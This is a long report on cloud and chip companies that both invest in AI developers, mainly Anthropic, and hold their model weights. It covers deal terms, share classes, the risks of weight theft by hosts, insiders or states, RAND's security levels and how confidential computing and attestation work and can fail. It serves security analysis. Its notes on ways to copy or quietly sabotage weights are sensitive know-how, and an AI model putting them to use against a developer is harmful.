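# Cloud and chip companies as investors that hold an AI developer's model weights

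## How computing is paid for with equity, and where the weights end up

Companies that build large AI models need more computing than they can afford to own. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rent most of theirs from other firms, some of which, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have become their biggest investors. In a compute-for-equity deal, the supplier invests in the developer, and the developer promises to spend a larger sum on the supplier's computers or chips. If the supplier also runs the data centres, the developer's models are stored on the supplier's machines, so the supplier holds copies of the models as well as shares in the company.

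### Weights, chips and clouds

A model of this kind is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine what it does with any input. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, measures how far the output is from a target, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a customer sends a question and a computer uses the weights to calculate an answer.

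A model's weights are just a file. A trillion weights, at one or two bytes each, take up one or two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware and software can run the model without the developer's help.

Training and inference both need accelerators, chips that do large amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. Nvidia and AMD sell accelerators (their GPUs) for other companies to operate. Google and Amazon design their own (the TPU and Trainium, respectively) and rent them out. A cloud service provider rents out computing in its own data centres. Amazon does this through its subsidiary AWS, Google through Google Cloud, and Microsoft through Azure. A developer's host is the company that operates the data centre where the developer's weights are stored.

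### Shares, licences, custody and control

Share ownership, licences, custody and control are different things that are easy to confuse. Shares give their owner a claim on the developer's future profits and sometimes a vote. A licence is legal permission to use the developer's technology, such as the one Microsoft has for OpenAI's. Custody is physical possession of the machines that store the weights, whoever owns the weights under the contract. Control is the power to decide what the developer does, including who runs it, what it trains and when it releases a model.

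Custody of a model's weights, shares in its developer, voting power and a licence to use the weights can each exist without the others. Oracle has custody of machines that run OpenAI's models but has no known stake in the company. Nvidia owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, while other firms operate most of the chips it sells. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a majority of the ordinary shareholder vote through a single share that carries no economic rights. A licence is of little use until its holder receives the weights file, and a host without a licence has the file but no right to use it for its own purposes.

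### One deal, step by step

Amazon's agreement with Anthropic in April 2026 shows how the money moves. Amazon had already invested $8 billion. It now put in another $5 billion at once and promised up to $20 billion more, and Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years. Anthropic and Amazon gave the same figures in their own announcements, and Amazon added that the later $20 billion depends on "certain commercial milestones". In exchange for its spending Anthropic secured up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. (The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they draw; one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

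How lopsided is that? It depends on how much of the equity one counts.

| Amazon's equity | Amount | Anthropic's spending per dollar of equity |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in April 2026 | $5bn | $20 |
| Everything paid up to then | $13bn | about $7.70 |
| All the new money, paid and conditional | $25bn | $4 |
| Everything, old and new | $33bn | about $3 |

Four to one is probably the figure to remember, because it compares one side's new promises with the other's.

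The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic gets $5B investment from Amazon* (2026) correctly adds that Anthropic will use the money to buy Amazon chips, but this makes the deal look more circular than it is. Anthropic's commitment of $100 billion over ten years averages $10 billion a year, so $5 billion covers six months and Amazon's full $25 billion covers two and a half years. Customers and other investors have to supply the remaining $75 billion.

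Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55 percent of its revenue a year later. In 2025, then, Anthropic needed investors' money to cover these costs. By 2026 sales covered them, and the equity was used to reserve capacity years ahead.

Amazon pays $5 billion and receives nonvoting preferred shares. Anthropic pays AWS for computing as it uses it, and Amazon books those payments as cloud revenue. Anthropic trains Claude on AWS's machines and then sells access to it, partly through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. On such sales, the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026), so a good deal of Anthropic's income passes through Amazon.

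According to Zinner, Amazon's later investment becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon. By November, Amazon's total investment had reached about $18 billion, which suggests that one step had already happened.

Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon through April 2036, "regardless of actual usage", according to its stock-market filing. If it spends less, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. It can end the contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

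Part of Amazon's stake in Anthropic consists of $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans. These were supposed to convert into shares, but most could not because an agreed cap limits Amazon to 12 percent of the company. If the loans come due before they convert, Amazon can recover the money by paying Anthropic less under certain other agreements. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in the investment newsletter *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, calculates a conversion price of about $3.37 a share, compared with the $83 at which Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. At $83 a share, the loans amount to a claim worth about $152.8 billion, so Amazon would surely prefer shares to repayment.

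Amazon's equity in Anthropic is a major asset in its own right, not just a way to win a hosting customer. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Amazon valued its whole Anthropic position at $238.7 billion at the end of September. That is more than twice the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon over ten years, and most of that spending will go on Amazon's own costs.

### Why hosting follows

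The developer's commitment to spend money on the investor's computing requires it to hand over its weights, because the weights must be on the machines that train and run the model. The share purchase itself does not require this.

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of accelerators with fast links between them, in one building or a few neighbouring ones. The weights stay in the chips' memory throughout the run, and the training program periodically saves copies to nearby storage so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. The cluster's operator therefore has both the finished weights and a series of half-finished ones in its buildings. Anthropic's main operator is Amazon. The two companies built Project Rainier, a cluster that launched with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips, and by April 2026 Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and run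 Claude. Amazon says Anthropic also uses Rainier to build future versions of Claude, so Amazon's machines hold models that nobody outside Anthropic has yet used.

Inference requires multiple copies of the weights, because each group of accelerators that runs the model must hold a full copy in its own memory, and a popular model needs many such groups. The groups need to be in different parts of the world because customers want quick answers and some want their data to stay in their own region. The April deal covers more inference capacity in Asia and Europe, and more than 100,000 customers run Claude on Bedrock. A service of that size needs copies in more than one building, though neither company's announcement gives the number of copies or regions.

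Amazon is only one of several hosts. When Anthropic announced a funding round in May 2026, it listed new capacity from Amazon, from Google together with the chip designer Broadcom, and from SpaceX, and described Claude as the first frontier model on all three of the largest cloud platforms. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic spent years building to move work between Trainium chips, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, depending on what suits each job. Using several suppliers is sensible for a developer that rents its computing, because no single supplier can dictate terms, but it also means that more companies have the weights.

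EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that a few suppliers, including cloud companies, provided most of Anthropic's computing capacity in the first nine months of 2026 under multi-year contracts.

Anthropic has started on an alternative called Anthropic Direct. Partner companies find the land, power and buildings and then manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the equipment inside from Broadcom for about $125.2 billion over five years. This would move custody of the weights away from companies that sell rival models, which is part of the aim. Anthropic would still not have custody itself, because the partner companies would run the buildings.

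### Shares without votes

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document that US law requires before such a sale, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | "Primarily strategic business partners" | None, except where law requires | Same as Class A |
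| F | A company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Amazon and Google hold only Class N stock, so they share fully in Anthropic's profits but have almost no say in how the company is run. When a partner sells Class N stock to an unaffiliated buyer, it generally converts to Class A, which carries a vote. Anthropic kept the same wording in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed two days before trading began.

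The partners' stakes grew at the listing. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC had together bought about $26.0 billion of Class N shares. Every one of them is a supplier, directly or further up the chain: Micron makes memory chips and TSMC manufactures processors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts Amazon's holding at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent. If all of Amazon's loans converted, it would have 23.6 percent. (Amazon's 14.6 percent sits above its 12 percent cap, so the cap presumably uses a broader share count.)

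Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic's lists of principal holders and related persons cover only holders of voting stock. Because the investors with the largest commercial dealings with the company have no vote, they are missing from the sections where a reader would look for them. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that they may learn things about its business that help their own.

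### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Reporters took different totals from the October filing because they counted different things. Forlini added $417 billion of signed contracts to an estimate for capacity that arrives after 2028, reaching $542 billion to $567 billion. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion when chip leases are included. Anthropic then filled in figures it had left blank. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports a total of $895.4 billion.

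Where Claude's weights end up depends less on the total Anthropic has committed to spend than on how binding each commitment is. As of the final prospectus, Anthropic owed minimum payments of at least $278.5 billion whether or not it uses the machines, with $110.0 billion going to Amazon, about $121.3 billion to Google and $47.2 billion to Microsoft. Those three companies are therefore nearly certain to have Claude's weights in their data centres into the 2030s. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) identifies another $213.8 billion in commitments that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals, or that one side can terminate. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for further capacity on Google's TPUs between 2028 and 2031, but Google is only one of the providers, so some of its chips will evidently run Claude in other companies' data centres.

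### Who owns, who hosts and who competes

The table shows the main relationships at the end of November 2026. OpenAI has made no filing like Anthropic's, so the figures for its contracts are rougher. They come mostly from a running tally in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026).

| Company | Equity | Hosting | Chip supply | Rival models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
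| Amazon | Anthropic: 14.6%, non-voting, plus convertible loans. OpenAI: also an investor | Anthropic: at least $110.0bn to April 2036. OpenAI: about $138bn | Its own Trainium | Nova |
| Google | Anthropic: 13.4%, non-voting | Anthropic: at least about $121.3bn to July 2033 | Its own TPU | Gemini |
| Microsoft | Anthropic: $1.0bn of shares bought in November 2026. OpenAI: major shareholder | Anthropic: at least $47.2bn to June 2033. OpenAI: $250bn | Mostly other makers' chips | MAI |
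| Nvidia | Anthropic: $10.0bn, about 0.9%. OpenAI: $30bn | None of note | GPUs, through the hosts | Nemotron |
| AMD | Anthropic: $2.5bn, out of up to $5.0bn promised. OpenAI: none known | None of note | GPUs | None at the frontier |
| Oracle | None known | OpenAI: about $300bn | Other makers' chips | None at the frontier |
| SpaceX | None known | Anthropic: up to $120.5bn, into 2029 | Nvidia GPUs that it owns | Grok |

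Amazon and Google each own a large stake in Anthropic, run its models, design the chips those models run on, and sell a competing model to many of the same customers. Microsoft comes close to filling all four roles, but its stake in Anthropic is small. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft committed $5 billion to the company in late 2025, alongside $10 billion from Nvidia.

A chip seller can own a large stake in an AI developer without holding its model weights. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) traces Nvidia's $30 billion stake in OpenAI back to a much larger letter of intent. That stake is more than Amazon has put into Anthropic, but Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX and others operate the buildings where Nvidia's GPUs run, and those operators have the weights. The size of an investment is therefore a poor guide to who could copy a model.

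In AMD's deal with OpenAI, the supplier gives equity to the customer, so OpenAI may end up owning part of AMD. Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to a build-out of 6 gigawatts on AMD hardware, and that AMD gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The first specialist cloud company to agree to host OpenAI on AMD chips is TensorWave, which will provide 457 megawatts for six years, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026). TensorWave has 35 megawatts installed today. This small company, little known outside the industry, will hold the OpenAI model weights that run on its AMD chips, rather than AMD itself.

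Oracle is only a host. It expects about $300 billion from OpenAI and has had to raise money to build the capacity. ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026) reports that Oracle said in November it had completed the financing for its current round of investment. Like Amazon, Oracle has custody of a developer's weights, but it has no stake in the developer and no rival model. Comparing the two therefore helps separate the risks of hosting alone, which apply to Oracle, from those of combining roles, which do not.

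### The rival as landlord

SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026, and with it the Colossus data centres. In May it rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which was short of computing capacity. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, attributes the rental to delays on the network and mismatched chips, which SpaceX ran into when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres for Grok.

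*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms each company filed for the computing Anthropic buys from SpaceX. As of June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, and either side could give notice after the first three months. By October there were two agreements, worth up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. The monthly total will be about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December. Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, as press reports often mention, but neither can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so the earliest exits are early April and the end of May 2027.

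The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that the clause lets SpaceX cancel if computing grows scarce and offer the same machines back at two or three times the price. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, answered that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX's income would fall if computing became cheap. IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports both arguments. Musk's argument has merit because a single customer, which Bloomberg identifies as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and SpaceX would probably be reluctant to lose it. Palihapitiya's does too, because Anthropic's alternatives will take time to arrive. Of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments, Anthropic expects to spend only about $4.3 billion by the end of September 2027. If the shortage lasts, SpaceX has the stronger bargaining position through most of next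 year.

The price hardly matters for custody of the weights. SpaceX, a direct competitor with no known shares in Anthropic and no stake in its success beyond the rent, operates the machines on which Claude runs. It also does not need Anthropic to stay. In June it told the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission that, if the agreements ended, it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

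## What a host can reach that a shareholder cannot

If Amazon sold all its Anthropic shares, the file containing Claude's weights would still be on its machines. What Amazon could do with the file depends on what protects the weights at each step between the disk and the chip, and on who runs that protection.

### From the disk to the chip

When nobody is running a model, its weights sit on disks in the host's data centre. The large cloud providers encrypt stored files by default. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study that drew on interviews with about 30 experts, lists encryption in storage among the most basic precautions against theft.

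But anyone who has the key can undo the encryption. Customers commonly keep their keys in a key management service, which stores keys and releases them to approved programs, and the cloud provider often runs this service too. This arrangement protects against someone who steals a disk, but much less against a company that runs both the disks and the key service.

To run the model, servers fetch the weights over the network and load them into the accelerators. Traffic between data centres is normally encrypted, but the fast links between accelerators inside a data centre often carry data unencrypted, because encryption slows them down. The weights are normally readable in the accelerator's own memory too, since the chip has to do arithmetic on them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI against the most capable states, therefore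 calls for tamper protection around that memory. Confidential computing, on which Anthropic has published design principles, is meant to keep the machine's operator from reading data in use, but current commercial versions are not guaranteed to withstand physical attack.

| Stage | Who operates the equipment | Normally encrypted? |
|---|---|---|
| Disks | Host | Yes, often with keys in the host's own service |
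| Network between data centres | Host, sometimes over leased lines | Yes |
| Server memory, on the way to the accelerator | Host | Usually not |
| Links between accelerators | Host | Often not |
| Accelerator memory | Host | Usually not during computation |

The developer can log who reads the weights through its own software. Hosts also restrict which of their employees can log in to a customer's machines or open up a server, but they write and enforce those rules themselves.

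A host is also unusually well placed to use the weights it holds. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and less than half a cent for producing about 750 words with a finished model. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and needs only suitable chips and the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts connect), which the weights may reveal. The host already has chips set up for that exact model, with the developer's software running on them.

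### Shareholder and host compared

| | Minority shareholder (Nvidia in Anthropic) | Host without shares (Oracle for OpenAI) | Host with shares (Amazon for Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | None from the shares | Has the machines that store and run them | Same as a host without shares |
| Ability to alter them | None | Technically possible | Technically possible |
| Ability to cut off service | None | Yes, within the contract or in breach of it | Yes, at a cost to its own investment |
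| Knowledge of usage | Company accounts and whatever it negotiates | Measurements of the machines in use | Both |
| Motive | Wants the developer's value to rise | Wants the rent | Wants the rent and a higher share price, but also sells rival models |

Anyone who can write to the disk or memory holding the weights can in principle change them as well as read them. A developer can check for changes by computing a fingerprint of the file, a short number that changes if any part of the file does, and comparing it with the original fingerprint. The check is less reassuring when it runs on the host's machines. In *Security*, a talk on data-centre security, Thiergart (2025) warned of sabotage so gradual that a model merely underperforms and wastes its developer's resources. Thiergart had hostile states in mind, but a host has the access such sabotage would need.

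A host can learn about a customer's usage without looking at its code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies help governments enforce AI rules, and examined what a provider can learn this way. Billing records and basic hardware measurements are probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing it has used. They cannot show what data the customer trained on or which tests it ran.

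A host that sells its own models can see roughly when a rival starts a large training run, how big it is and how fast the rival's customer traffic is growing. This information would be useful to a regulator as well as a competitor. An ordinary shareholder gets only totals in the accounts, months later.

RAND lists investment as one attack route. An investor builds up influence over a developer and then uses it to obtain access, for example by promoting a collaboration that gives another institution's software legitimate access to the developer's systems. The investor still has to persuade or pressure someone at the developer, whereas a host can start with the servers in its own building.

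### Five exposures

When a host holds a developer's model weights, the developer is exposed to five events: theft by a single employee of the host, a decision by the host's executives, a break-in by a foreign state, a government order to the host, and withdrawal of service. A defence against one may be useless against another.

Data centres need technicians and engineers, and any of them might be dishonest. Thiergart gives the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Those were Google's own secrets, and most of the industry regards Google as a leader in security. RAND's defences against insiders include background checks, a rule that two people must approve sensitive actions, and training employees to report odd behaviour. It cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data,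 other people had noticed something concerning before the arrest. A developer can run such a programme for its own staff. It does not hire the host's staff and is not there to notice anything. (People disagree about whether these employees count as the developer's insiders at all, and Anthropic's security promises depend partly on the answer.)

A customer may not know who maintains the cloud systems it uses. In 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. US citizens with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", supervised the engineers but often lacked the technical skill to judge what they were doing. Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement, but the security plan it gave the department, which ProPublica obtained, did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China.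 ProPublica also found that Microsoft had used a similar system in a cloud for other parts of the government, which the Justice Department's Antitrust Division had used for its investigations.

ProPublica reported that the Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter about a "breach of trust" and opened an investigation into whether any of the engineers had compromised national security. The Pentagon then banned its cloud suppliers from using staff based in China on its systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers, ProPublica also reported. The reporting established a weakness but did not establish that anything was stolen. The Defense Department is about as demanding a customer as a cloud company can have, yet the arrangement lasted nearly a decade, so an AI developer may not know who maintains its machines either.

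The host's executives can get round most of the defences that stop a lone employee, because everyone whose approval the rules require works for them. Selling access to a copied Claude would be reckless, because people would probably recognise it and other cloud customers would leave. Studying the weights in private is a more plausible temptation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model. They also report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A host that competes with the developer could save a great deal of research by learning a few such techniques, without releasing anything that looked stolen.

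RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The models came from Meta and the French developer Mistral. Both apparently leaked through people the developer had given a copy, so neither is a case of a host taking a customer's weights. Known cases are a poor guide to how often that happens, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the host keeps many of the records that would show the copying.

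A foreign state may break into the host instead. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) examines the best-documented example, in which a group linked to China read mail at 22 organisations, including the US Commerce Secretary's. The Board was a US government panel that included private experts. The group had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens, which show that a user has logged in. It used the key to forge tokens, and a separate flaw let these open essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's hosted email service. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed doing so.

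The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department's security team had set up an alert based on a mailbox access log, which was available only to customers who paid for a premium service. By March 2024 Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, partly because other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked.

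Stealing weights this way would be harder than stealing email. A developer that kept its encryption keys elsewhere would be better protected, and a terabyte leaving a data centre is easier to spot than a mailbox. The thief could shrink the file, though. RAND notes that models still work decently at four bits per weight, so a trillion weights would fit in 500 gigabytes. The intrusion is more worrying for what it shows about detection. The host lost a key to a service used around the world, and found out because a customer had paid extra for a log.

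Governments can also use legal powers over a host. Heim and colleagues expect providers to give authorities information in response to warrants and similar powers, and RAND warns that governments can compel suppliers by law, or make secret agreements with them, to weaken their customers' security. It therefore matters where a host's staff and buildings are. Experts told ProPublica that Chinese citizens and companies can hardly resist a direct request from their country's security forces. Anthropic's expansion in Asia and Europe puts machines that run Claude within reach of more governments. Some governments may use force instead of a legal order. As an example of military takeover, RAND cites the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

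A host can withdraw service without copying the weights. If it stops supplying machines, the developer may still have its weights but not enough computers to run them. SpaceX has a mild form of this power, because it can leave its contracts with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. Heim and colleagues see a public benefit in the same power, since a provider could refuse to run a model that lacks a required licence or shut down one spreading like a computer worm.

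Using several hosts protects a developer against withdrawal but makes theft easier, because a thief needs only one copy.

### What shares add to custody

Owning shares in the developer affects decisions by the host's executives, chiefly whether to look at the weights and whether to cut the developer off. Amazon's investment in a developer would not deter a technician from selling a copy of the weights or a foreign intelligence service from stealing one.

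At Amazon's own September valuation, a 5 percent fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $12 billion, roughly what Anthropic must pay it in an average year. Hosts without shares also have reason to be careful, because they want to keep their customers. Oracle, for example, would suffer badly if OpenAI left. But these hosts have an interest in the developer's success mainly while the contract lasts, whereas a shareholder has one for as long as it holds the shares.

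This restraint works only on harm that investors can see. If Amazon cut off Anthropic or released a copy of Claude, its stake in Anthropic would lose value. If Amazon's researchers quietly studied the weights, the stake would probably keep its value, and Amazon would also gain Anthropic's techniques. A large stake is therefore good reason to expect that a host will keep the service running, but it gives little assurance that the host won't study the weights.

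A host's motive to look at the weights comes from selling rival models, whether or not it owns shares in the developer. SpaceX has that motive and no investment to restrain it, which is a worse combination than Amazon's. Microsoft is harder to place because it owns far more of OpenAI than of Anthropic, so a setback for Anthropic might raise the total value of its investments.

Shares also give the host more bargaining power. Even without a vote, Amazon can offer or withhold both money and machines, while Oracle can bargain only with machines. Amazon's money gave it more bargaining power in 2025 than it does now that sales cover Anthropic's computing bills.

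On the whole, a host's shares in the developer probably make its executives somewhat safer custodians of the model weights, but they also weaken the developer's bargaining position.

### RAND's security levels

RAND sorts defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should be able to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still use the scale but call the levels WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish protecting weights from protecting research ideas.

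| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it requires of a rented data centre |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An ordinary guarded cloud site; encryption in storage and over untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Restricted entry, which standard cloud providers already have; stronger encryption and managed keys |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A cloud network reserved for sensitive data; no machines shared with other customers; suppliers as secure as the developer |
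| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | At least a separate room for the developer's hardware; physical limits on outgoing data; confidential computing when available |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolation from outside networks, with very narrow exceptions; nobody works alone; protection equal to that of top-secret material |

Renting from a cloud company helps a developer meet RAND's security levels up to SL2. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 covers insiders and allows a developer to store weights with a cloud provider, but it also requires that no third-party service has access to them. A developer that uses a cloud provider can therefore meet this requirement only if the provider can hold the weights without having access to them.

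RAND's suggestions for SL3 include limiting how much data can leave the system that holds the weights. A researcher might get a quota of one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need more than 40 years to remove a 500-gigabyte model, though fifty people could do it in ten months. The quota restricts people who reach the weights through the developer's software, but a technician with physical access to the machine doesn't have to use that software. For SL4, RAND suggests enforcing the limit in hardware, such as with cables that can carry only so much data. This is much better, provided the developer can be sure which cables the host has installed.

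RAND suspected in 2024 that a standard cloud service could not meet SL4 but that a more specialised one might. SL4 also requires a developer to vet its investors in case they put pressure on its security, so a company that both invests and hosts would need to be checked in both roles. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

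SL5 was out of reach in 2024, and work since then has moved towards special buildings. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running finished models. Under the draft, at least two people with the highest clearance must be present wherever the most sensitive systems are, and anyone without that clearance, including vendors, needs a constant escort. At a rented site, the host's technicians would therefore need escorts unless they had been through the same vetting. Escorts are of little use if they lack the skill to follow what the visitor is doing, as happened with Microsoft's digital escorts.

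Developers were some way from this in May 2025, when Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few adopting parts of SL4. That estimate is now 18 months old. If it was roughly right, most leading developers were only beginning to defend against their own insiders, let alone a host's.

### The case for a large host

Many developers would still be less safe hosting their own weights. Heim and colleagues argue that large providers can spread the cost of guards, specialists and monitoring over many customers, and that they have strong commercial reasons to protect clients' data, which in some cases includes classified government files. RAND advises small and medium-sized organisations to rely on large, trusted platforms rather than build their own security tools, which would be likely to introduce new weaknesses. A start-up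 that moved its weights out of Amazon's data centres to avoid Amazon's staff might well make the weights easier for criminals and foreign states to steal.

This is a strong argument about outside attackers, but it has little bearing on what the host's own executives might do, or on government orders. Size also adds a risk, because a break-in at a large provider can give attackers access to many customers at once, as the Cyber Safety Review Board warned. Large providers also differ in how careful they are. The Board found that Microsoft, one of the biggest, lacked controls that others had.

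The argument also depends on the developer's resources. RAND expects very well-resourced organisations to gain more from adding protections of their own, and Anthropic, which has hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments, can now afford a security team. Heim and colleagues stress that the provider's precautions can fail if the developer is careless, so a developer that moves to a good host still needs that team.

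The argument is weakest for newer hosts. TensorWave will have OpenAI's weights on its machines, but a company that small is unlikely to have anything like Amazon's security organisation.

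## Technical limits on what the host can see

A host's motives would matter much less if it could run a model without being able to read the weights, which is what confidential computing is meant to allow. It works fairly well against a dishonest technician at a keyboard, but much less well against a company that can open up its own servers. Amazon and Google also designed the Trainium and TPU chips that they run in their data centers.

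### Why the weights have to be readable

An accelerator normally has to work on unencrypted weights, so the host's machine must eventually hold both the encrypted file and its key, however carefully the developer protects the weights on disk and on the network. Cohere's *Security Model*, which explains the Canadian AI developer's encrypted service to customers, warns that without confidential computing, the company supplying the machines can read anything in their memory.

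Two mathematical methods would let a model run without exposing its weights to the host. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an answer that only the holder of the key can read. Multi-party computation divides the work among several companies so that none of them sees the real numbers unless enough of them collude. Both can handle small jobs, such as producing a digital signature. But *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review of a Google system by the security consultancy NCC Group, says that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than that. For the foreseeable future, then, the weights have to be readable somewhere, and what matters in practice is who can access them there.

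### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing uses hardware that reserves part of a machine for one program and locks out everything else. That includes the operating system and the hypervisor, the host's software for dividing a server among several customers. Engineers call the reserved part a trusted execution environment, or an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how a developer could use one to run a model on somebody else's computers:

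1. The host starts the enclave. The processor keeps the enclave's memory out of reach of the host's software and turns off the debugging tools that would show what the program is doing.
2. The hardware measures the program. It computes a fingerprint of the program and of the software that started before it.
3. The hardware signs a document containing those fingerprints, together with a new public key that the enclave has just created. Producing this document is called attestation.
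4. The enclave sends the document to a key service. The service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the program the developer approved. If everything matches, it encrypts the key to the weights so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it back.
5. The enclave copies the encrypted weights from ordinary storage, decrypts them and runs the model with the accelerator.

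The fingerprint is useful only if the developer knows what the program does. A host that built the program itself could add code that copies the weights out, and the fingerprint would match that altered version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want both sides to be able to read the source code. Ideally, each side would also compile it separately and get identical files. If a developer retires a flawed program but forgets to remove its fingerprint from the approved list, an attacker can also start the old program and ask for the key.

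Everything after step 2 relies on the signing key in the hardware. Anyone who has that key can sign a document describing an enclave that does not exist. The component that holds the key and the company behind it are the root of trust. If the component signs false documents or the company is dishonest, none of the later checks will reveal it.

### What Anthropic and Pattern Labs proposed

Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, published their design in June 2025. They assume the attacker controls every machine, network and storage system outside the enclave, and they let the developer treat the host as that attacker. This assumption is much harsher than the one behind an ordinary cloud contract.

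Much of the design concerns where to keep the key.

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's account with the host | Convenient, and may already support enclaves | The host can reach it, and so can anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account |
| The developer's own machine, possibly at another cloud company | Out of the host's reach | The developer must build a secure service and check attestations correctly |
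| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | Difficult to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring a key service inside the enclave. For especially dangerous models, they also suggest connecting the key service only when an enclave needs to load the weights.

Many of the parts needed to limit what the host can see are already in use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell enclaves, and Nvidia has built confidential computing into its accelerators since the H100. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a commercial service that runs models on Nvidia GPUs with this feature enabled.

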